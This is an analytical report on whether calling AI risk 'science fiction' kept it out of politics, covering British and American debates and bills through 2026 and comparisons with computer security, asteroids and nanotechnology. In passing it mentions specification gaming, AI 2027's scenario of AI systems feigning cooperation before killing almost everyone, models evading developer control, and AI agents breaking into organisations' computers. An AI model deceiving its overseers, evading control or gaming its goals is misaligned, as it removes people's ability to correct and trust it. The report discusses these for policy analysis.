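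Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, complained of "lurid forecasts of doom" in the media and said the committee was certainly not of the school of Elon Musk. He also dismissed blind optimism. Baroness Grender, another member, recalled that the Daily Mail had covered the committee's report under a headline about killer robots, although the committee had made clear that the report was not about robots. In her own experience, though, people seemed more bored than afraid. When she explained AI to a group of parents, they lost interest until she asked whether they used an app to find out when the bus was coming.

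The Bishop of Oxford said that when he joined the committee, he lay awake worrying about conscious machines, killer robots and AGI. During the inquiry he decided that those dangers were probably more than a generation away, and began to lie awake over what AI was already doing to politics and jobs. His mental picture of AI changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collects data. Fiction seems to have drawn his attention to the long-term risks, and expert evidence seems to have shifted it to AI's present effects.

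Another peer, the sociologist Lord Giddens, thought there were good logical reasons why machines would never match general human intelligence. Lord Rees, the astronomer who had worried in 2013 that disaster films might dull the public to real catastrophes, cited Brooks's opinion that the boldest projections would remain science fiction for a long time. But he thought it would be rash to predict the following twenty years. Lord Reid, a former defence secretary, brought a version of Wiener's argument to Parliament, and nobody called it fanciful. He described specification gaming, in which a system achieves its goal by a method nobody intended, and warned that self-driving cars might develop bad behaviour because of the goals they had been given.

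Lord Henley, the minister who replied, talked mostly about skills, research funding, data and ethics, and did not mention superintelligence. He worried that fear or clumsy rules would hold back a promising industry. He agreed that the government should engage the public so that AI did not meet the same resistance as genetically modified crops, and he warned against bad regulation by recalling the law that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car.

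A follow-up Lords report, *No Room for Complacency*, came out in December 2020, but peers did not debate it until May 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

### The subject that most resembled the film

Governments gave autonomous weapons more formal attention than superintelligence, even though no other part of AI policy looks so much like *The Terminator*. This suggests that governments did not avoid subjects just because they resembled films. According to the White House report, agencies were working on a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The Lords committee called military AI perhaps the most emotive and high-stakes area of development, and thought it deserved its own full inquiry.

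Countries had also been discussing the weapons in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on especially cruel or injurious arms. Lord Browne, another former defence secretary, told the Lords in 2018 that almost every delegate wanted people to keep ultimate control, but that the talks kept ending with a recommendation to meet again the next year. He blamed disagreement over definitions and a lack of leadership from the major military powers. Britain had made agreement harder by using a definition of "autonomous" that, according to Clement-Jones, no other country shared. Browne asked for the full inquiry to begin at once. Henley replied only that the government was continuing to engage internationally.

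## Has the science-fiction dismissal lost its force since 2023?

Calling warnings about advanced AI science fiction no longer keeps them out of politics. Since 2023 heads of government have spoken in public about people losing control of AI, and by December 2026 legislators in Washington and London had proposed bills to license, slow or ban the most advanced systems. None of the American bills had become law. Their opponents mostly object to the cost, the danger of falling behind China and the difficulty of defining what a ban would cover, none of which depends on dismissing the risk as science fiction.

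### How extinction entered official speech

On 30 March 2023 a Fox News reporter told the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to one expert, Yudkowsky, "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development stopped. People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre joked about the reporter's delivery. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that pollsters later put to the public. When the subject came up again at a briefing, Jean-Pierre answered soberly that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the government had to reduce its risks.

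The danger sounded as much like a film plot in May as it had in March, but the people giving the warning had changed. They now included Bengio, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A warning about a machine is harder to ridicule when it comes from the people building it. Politicians could still misunderstand the warning without ridiculing it. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind.

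Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center's statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, and proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which became law in 2024. A voluntary code of practice under the act, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess.

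The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech on 26 October that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could completely lose control of a superintelligent AI, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. A week later he held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction, and it committed the signatories to little beyond research and more meetings. Sunak also set up what is now called the AI Security Institute, a government body to test advanced models.

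The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, was in London for the summit and wanted governments to spend as much effort on harm that was already happening as on the larger danger. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was disputing priorities and didn't call the larger danger imaginary.

A film did have a small influence on American policy that autumn, though not the kind Eden complained of. President Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he would have found "plenty more to worry about" in the film. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the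 government. He had been meeting AI experts for months, so the film is unlikely to have caused the order, but it plainly didn't make him think the subject was silly.

By the end of 2023, people who thought the fear of AGI was silly were complaining that nobody listened to them. That December, the columnist Andrew Orlowski wrote that the "policy elites" had become immersed in a giant work of collaborative science fiction, and he called the fear "QAnon for posh people". He quotes both remarks in *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), an article in spiked, a British online magazine hostile to most regulation.

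### California's SB 1047

Politicians can call a risk serious without regulating anyone. The first large test of whether they would legislate came in California in 2024, with a bill called SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

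Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, told the Financial Times that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks" and would frighten anyone who dared to innovate. This is a plain example of the science-fiction dismissal, though Ng combined it with an argument about cost. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, made a similar objection without mentioning science fiction. She said that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation. OpenAI opposed the bill because it preferred federal rules and feared that engineers and companies would leave the state. Other critics worried that developers who published open models, which anyone can download and modify, might be held responsible for what strangers later did with them.

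The legislature passed the bill anyway. On 17 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Blumenthal held another Senate hearing, this time with former employees of AI companies. He said that the idea of machines as clever as people was "very far from science fiction" and cited predictions that they were one to three years away.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. He wrote that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was doing anything risky. He added that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. While considering the bill, he had publicly distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, which is close to Ng's objection but more polite, so a feeling that the danger was fanciful may have influenced the veto. If so, it had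 faded by September 2025, when he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and causing mass deaths or enormous damage.

### Paris, AI 2027 and a call for prohibition

Governments lost interest in AI safety in 2025 without anyone needing to ridicule it as science fiction. The successor to the Bletchley summit, held in Paris in February, was called the AI Action Summit and dealt mostly with investment and public benefit. The new American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which Britain considered too vague about global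 governance and too thin on national security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Two months later a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a piece of fiction written to influence policy. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over the work of AI research and improve faster than anyone can check them. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China, and the systems pretend to cooperate until they no longer need people, then kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, and a small committee ends up with control of the systems and a great deal of power over everyone else.

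*AI 2027* backs its story with separate forecasts of computing power and research speed, and gives median dates somewhat later than 2027. The forecasts answer part of Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence, because a reader can dispute them without arguing about the plot. But the plot is still very detailed, which makes *AI 2027* a poor way to judge how likely losing control is, although it is a reasonable way to show what that could look like.

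Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, a warning written as fiction. If politicians rejected warnings for resembling fiction, this one should have done especially badly. Asked whether the United States might ever need to pause, Vance wondered what would happen if America stopped and China did not, and whether Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. He had dismissed hand-wringing in Paris, but he evidently thought AI could become powerful enough to enslave a country, even though he disagreed with the warning about what to do.

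The next month, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, introduced the danger of rogue AI at a hearing by showing a clip from *The Matrix*. Researchers had tried for decades to distance themselves from that film, but Krishnamoorthi used it to persuade his colleagues.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Under the statement, disagreement among experts would be a reason to delay development, although opponents of regulation usually treat it as a reason to delay making rules.

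### Washington in 2026

American legislators were working on advanced AI before the alarm of September 2026. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says, without apparent embarrassment, that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, and that it would keep the United States in the lead.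 But progress was slow, and in mid-September Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the response. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that Washington needed to wake up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of the House on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who led a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, pointed on a daytime television programme to legislation on "catastrophic risks". President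 Trump said he had no such concerns.

These politicians were responding to a prediction of human extinction from two people most of them had presumably never heard of. In 2016 they might have answered the same prediction with an awkward joke. But the two men worked at a leading AI company, and the news came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers, so the politicians had more to consider than a frightening idea.

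The alarm also spread well beyond groups that specialise in AI. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that the most advanced systems presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and asked for binding government standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, which tests consumer products, and the Institute for Family Studies.

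A week later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure, a bill that would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

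By early December there were three more detailed proposals in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours strong rules. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | How strict it is |
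|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval needed before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

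The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with Good's intelligence explosion. The draft would let a federal agency require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most provisions would take effect after 18 months, although the government could order an emergency halt almost at once.

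None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. This may also have lost the bills support. Obernolte, who wanted uniform national rules, had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them whatever their colleagues think of the danger.

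Trump's administration had also acted, despite his remark in September. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had given developers of advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### London in 2026

In early 2026, British ministers sounded much as they had in 2018. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) covers a House of Lords question on 26 January and records the reply that people were still debating what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable. In a debate on 8 January, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax begged the government to protect humanity from extinction and feared there might be only about five years to do it. Lord Ranger, a fellow Conservative,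 was not persuaded. According to the same site, he told the Lords on 3 February that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and that British AI companies were currently in a global battle. The Lords committee had found the same two objections, timing and trade, sufficient in 2018.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying and operating such systems and create powers to monitor for them. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not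 the right approach. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Sobel presented his as a way to make the government reckon with the threat, and described recent events as an early warning shot.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which spent the same month on different dangers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a general AI law and a single regulator, so that people know when AI is involved in decisions about them and can seek redress. Sobel saw no need to choose between present and future harm. By contrast, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described ministers who wanted global leadership on regulation but couldn't agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

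The House of Commons first debated regulating advanced AI in its main chamber on 19 November 2026, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). This delay of more than three years after Bletchley is the best evidence in the British record that Eden's "policy vacuum" lasted a long time. MPs had discussed the subject in committees, but the full House had evidently not considered it important enough to debate. Lake, a Welsh nationalist, based his argument on the break-ins and Coxon's warning.

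Eleven days later Burnham spent about 20 minutes on AI when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also said that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people in the AI laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

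Burnham then proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI for good purposes. According to the Prime Minister's Office news release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

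In 2016 the White House treated uncertainty about superintelligence as a reason to change little, whereas Burnham took the institute's uncertainty as a reason for governments to act urgently. The two cases differ in how soon the danger might come and how much evidence there is of it. Burnham admitted he had changed his mind within four months. He told the committee that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and that it was "unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed".

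Orlowski was appalled. In the article that quotes his earlier remarks, he wrote that in 2023 everyone had chuckled at an MP who wondered whether an omnipotent AI might kill all the cows, but that nobody was laughing now. He thought the science fiction had become official policy, and that talk of a tipping point would let the government pass laws without proper scrutiny, as he believes it has on climate change. The online magazine spiked reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had gone further than Burnham, saying he was "incredibly worried" about developments that could lead to human extinction. Orlowski still dismisses such fears as science fiction, but he says the dismissal no longer works.

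### Did companies copy the tobacco firms?

In 2018 Baum suggested that AI companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies had done this from the 1950s, paying to keep alive the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. Baum called this politicised scepticism, meaning doubt that someone voices in public for a purpose other than understanding the question better. He saw only hints of it in AI at the time, and he didn't claim that the sceptics were wrong.

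He did think the tactic would work unusually well. The companies that would create the danger employ many of the experts on it. Honest scepticism was already common among computer scientists, so companies would have many respectable people to quote. Nobody can settle the question by experiment before a superintelligence exists. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people would look for answers.

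Showing that this has happened would require evidence that companies paid to spread doubt about the danger, and preferably that they did so while believing the danger was real. The tobacco firms' internal documents eventually showed both. The evidence on AI companies is quite different, although they have lobbied. Time magazine obtained a paper in which OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk systems, and so should be exempt from the AI Act's strictest rules. But OpenAI was arguing about legal categories, and within months Altman was warning audiences about extinction.

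The campaign against SB 1047 came closer. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator both fought the bill, and opponents spread the claim that developers might go to prison under it. The bill's perjury penalties applied to people who knowingly lied to the state, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, listed the claim among several misrepresentations. But this was misinformation about a law, not about whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had published an essay in 2023 calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He has a great deal of money at stake, but he may well believe what he wrote, and a financial interest alone doesn't make an opinion politicised in Baum's sense.

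The largest documented spending has avoided the question of extinction. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts for immigration enforcement. An associated group spent $10 million promoting AI's benefits and the case for one national rulebook. Unlike tobacco firms, which had to make smokers doubt the evidence about cancer, these campaigners seem to have decided that they could win without mentioning extinction, which is prudent if most voters are already worried about it.

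Money also goes to the side that wants stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor them, and a foundation concerned about AI risk has paid for policy advisers in Congress. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. He was questioning the company's motives rather than the danger, but his accusation presumably led some people to doubt the danger too.

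Baum mentioned an alternative that fits the record better, which is that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought commercial interests had outweighed the company's stated fears. But Anthropic may have draft­ed a weak bill so that a divided Congress would pass it, and its motives are no easier to determine than Andreessen's. Brockman's position is similarly puzzling, because he helped to fund Leading the Future, yet in late 2026 he and Altman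 called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

The tobacco strategy, in the strict sense, has not appeared on any documented scale. It still could, because Baum expected companies to spread doubt mainly when profits were at risk, and the bills of 2026 threaten profits far more than anything under consideration in 2018.

### Why the bills fail

The objections that do carry weight with legislators deserve an answer on their merits. The oldest is that audits, licences and liability are expensive, and a company like OpenAI can afford them more easily than a university or a start-up can. A House of Lords committee worried about this in 2024, when its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned that exaggerated predictions of an AI apocalypse, some from large technology firms, might lead the government to shut out smaller competitors. Applying rules only to the most expensive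 models partly answers this objection, though Newsom has replied that cheaper models can be dangerous too. Another objection is that delay harms patients if it postpones a medicine.

Competition with China is probably the most powerful objection to a ban in Washington, but it depends on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first can control it. If so, a country that stops alone may give a rival enormous power. Vance assumed this in his answer to Douthat. People who support a ban mostly believe that nobody could control superintelligence, so building it first would bring no advantage. That is why they ask for a treaty and why Burnham wants the G20 involved. China signed the Bletchley declaration, so an agreement may be possible, but it would be much harder to verify that no country was secretly training a model.

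Of the objections, overbroad definitions are the one that good drafting might fix, though not easily. A ban on machines "much more capable than people" has to specify which tasks and which people it means, and it needs a test that someone can run before the machine exists. The choice of tasks matters because by 2026 AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet still fail at ordinary chores. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to avoid this problem by also banning systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, replied in November that this would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is easier to define, but AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

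People can raise any of these objections while taking the warnings seriously, and some objections make sense only if the technology is as powerful as the people giving the warnings believe. A few of those who cite China or compliance costs may privately find the subject absurd and have picked a more respectable reason, which their speeches wouldn't necessarily reveal. But films don't easily explain the swings in official interest. *The Terminator* was equally famous in March and May 2023, in Paris in 2025 and in Westminster in 2026, while governments went from laughing at the warnings to holding a summit, lost interest, and came back with bills. Each change came after new people gave the warning, an administration changed, or machines did real damage.

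On this evidence, debate in Washington and London is no longer blocked, and science fiction does not explain why agreement fails. Dismissing advanced AI as science fiction may have made it easier to put the subject off in the past, when it looked remote. Legislators who first debated it properly in the autumn of 2026 now have to settle questions about liability, verification and definitions that they could have started on ten years earlier.

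## Have other technologies met the same obstacle?

If resemblance to science fiction kept governments from dealing with superintelligence, it should also have caused trouble for other technologies that resemble films. It did cause some in four such cases, where officials smirked, a space agency kept its distance and campaigners hesitated to start. But the resemblance does not explain which dangers governments acted on. They did most when experts could check that the danger was real and the remedy was cheap, and in one case a film prompted the check.

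### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses his home computer to break into the American air defence command, mistakes it for a game, and nearly starts a third world war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, he asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. MEL Magazine describes a room full of defence experts suppressing smirks. Three months earlier, Reagan had asked scientists to build lasers that could shoot down missiles in space, and many people already thought that idea was crazy.

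Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) traces a series of memos and studies from Reagan's question to NSDD-145, a classified directive Reagan signed 15 months later. Its full title was National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

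The film prompted Reagan to ask a question that Vessey could answer by finding out about real computers. Specialists had known the answer for years. In 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned that secrets would be hard to protect on computers that many people could reach from remote terminals. The film's writers consulted him about their plot, and his warning seems to have reached the president only once it was in the film.

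New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. But nearly every account relies on Kaplan, and some such policy would probably have come without the film. That same summer, the FBI was investigating young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film also didn't settle what the government should do. The directive gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a large role in protecting civilian computers, but in 1987 Congress moved much of that work to a civilian standards agency.

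### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Astronomers who warned about asteroids also had their warnings dismissed as science fiction. They called this the "giggle factor", which the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* explains as the tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings. Unlike people worried about superintelligence, the astronomers could quantify the danger. Geologists had counted the Moon's craters and dated its surface with rocks from the Apollo missions, which let them estimate the rate of impacts on the Earth as well. Astronomers used telescopes to make a rough count of the remaining asteroids.

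In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, the astronomer Clark Chapman (1998) told a House subcommittee that an asteroid about a mile wide could kill billions of people, mostly by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and ruining harvests. He put the chance of this at one in a few thousand over the next century. He also estimated an American's chance of dying in an impact at 1 in 20,000, the same as in a passenger aircraft crash. The two risks can be equal, even though aircraft crash every year and no asteroid has killed a large number of people in recorded history, because one impact could kill so many. If the chance of an impact that kills a quarter of humanity is 1 in 5,000 during a lifetime, each person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 20,000.

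According to Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), these estimates were robust by 1990 and not very different from ones scientists had made decades earlier. Yet a search did not receive substantial funding until years later. Some of the delay had nothing to do with ridicule. A 1981 workshop in Colorado produced a 90-page draft report on the hazard, but its chairman, Gene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions at first rejected Chapman and his colleague David Morrison's summary of the present-day danger, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the past.

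In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. Morrison led the search study, which proposed six telescopes at a cost of $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, well-known advocates of Reagan's missile defence programme, were prominent at the deflection study's workshop at Los Alamos in 1992, where many talks proposed using missile defence technology against small asteroids. Chapman and other astronomers objected that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Journalists, whom the organisers had kept out, wrote that old Cold Warriors were looking for a new enemy.

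Chapman thought the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller were at least partly why NASA would have little to do with the subject. The agency sent brief, watered-down reports to Congress in 1993, printed few copies and issued no press releases. But the NASA official in charge also saw the search as a competitor to the basic research he preferred, which would have been a reason to neglect it even without the ridicule. The public was not especially scornful. In a poll by the psychologist Paul Slovic in early 1993, only a quarter of people had heard of the hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists said about it, but cautious about plans to act on it, particularly military ones.

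In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see with small telescopes. Before the impacts had ended, Congress asked NASA for a new search plan. The resulting programme was cheaper, at about $60 million in all. Even though the public had seen the effects of a real collision, NASA advised against starting the programme because of budget pressure, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

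A limited breakthrough came in 1998. On 11 March astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, but they withdrew the warning the next day. Two films about impacts followed, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* describes Congress summoning astronomers and NASA officials while *Deep Impact* was drawing large audiences. At that hearing Chapman said that astronomers had found only 12 per cent of about 2,000 large asteroids that could strike the Earth, and that finding 90 per cent would take nearly a century at the current rate. Members of both parties criticised NASA. In July the agency announced an office for near-Earth objects and promised to roughly double its spending on the search.

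Chapman thought the two films were beginning to force more serious consideration of the danger, although he called *Armageddon* preposterous in almost every respect. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the false alarm in March, and NASA had already adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the large asteroids within ten years. But the films plainly did not make funding harder to get. One congressman, quoted by TerraDaily (2002), argued that if studios could put $100 million into a summer film, the country could give NASA the means to deal with the real threat. The astronomers had named their proposed search "Spaceguard" after a project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, so they evidently did not expect some association with science fiction to discredit them.

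American astronomers were still complaining about the giggling in 2000, when NASA was spending about $2 million a year on the asteroid search and was years behind schedule. In *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003), an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called it the biggest barrier they faced. Better detection had already lowered the estimated number of large asteroids by 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Threat of asteroid collision may be just a movie, after all*. The search continued despite the ridicule, and in 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90 per cent of the large asteroids. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. If ridicule held the programme back, it delayed it by perhaps a decade.

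### Nanotechnology and grey goo

A warning can also resemble fiction and describe something that most experts think will never happen. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would put molecules together precisely and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If the copying ran out of control, the machines might consume everything around them and leave what people came to call "grey goo". Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* brought the danger to a wide audience in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) turned it into a thriller.

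Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He and Drexler argued about it in four letters, which the journalist Rudy Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Smalley had claimed that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without help.

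Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said the machine would need something very like an enzyme to get the right one, and that known enzymes work in water, where they cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that he meant a factory with computers and conveyors, without enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. Smalley told him he was living in a pretend world. Neither could settle the matter by experiment, because nobody knew how to build the machine. In 2006 a panel of the American National Research Council concluded that calculations could not yet reliably predict how well such systems might work.

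Smalley and Drexler did agree that the public was getting a misleading picture. Smalley believed that talk of danger threatened support for the whole field, and he ended the exchange by complaining that Drexler and his allies had frightened children. Drexler thought that false reassurance would provoke a worse backlash. A few months later Drexler, who had helped to start the scare, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, which are also Eden's and Thierer's complaints. By then he and a colleague had worked out that a molecular factory would be simpler if it did not copy itself, so nobody would have much reason to build the kind that might escape.

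Smalley and Drexler also both had something to gain from how people defined nanotechnology. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the quarrel partly as a contest over whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for the field, with consequences for funding and legislation. Smalley was a leading advocate of a national research programme, and grey goo was bad publicity for it. Drexler wanted the government to fund molecular manufacturing, and argued that the danger of abuse was a reason for America and its allies to develop it first.

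The novel and the quarrel did not stop federal support for nanotechnology. In December 2003, two days after the date on the issue that carried the letters, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. This is some evidence against Thierer's argument that frightening fiction leads to bad laws, because this law was a likely place for that effect to appear.

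In Britain the scare may even have been useful. In the spring of 2003, remarks by Prince Charles led to what Physics World describes as banner headlines about grey goo. That June the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants in one of the study's workshops thought that self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, but some experts there wanted more research on whether tiny particles and tubes already in production might harm people's health. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* reports that the main campaign group on the subject had already set grey goo aside and called for a moratorium on research because the materials might be toxic.

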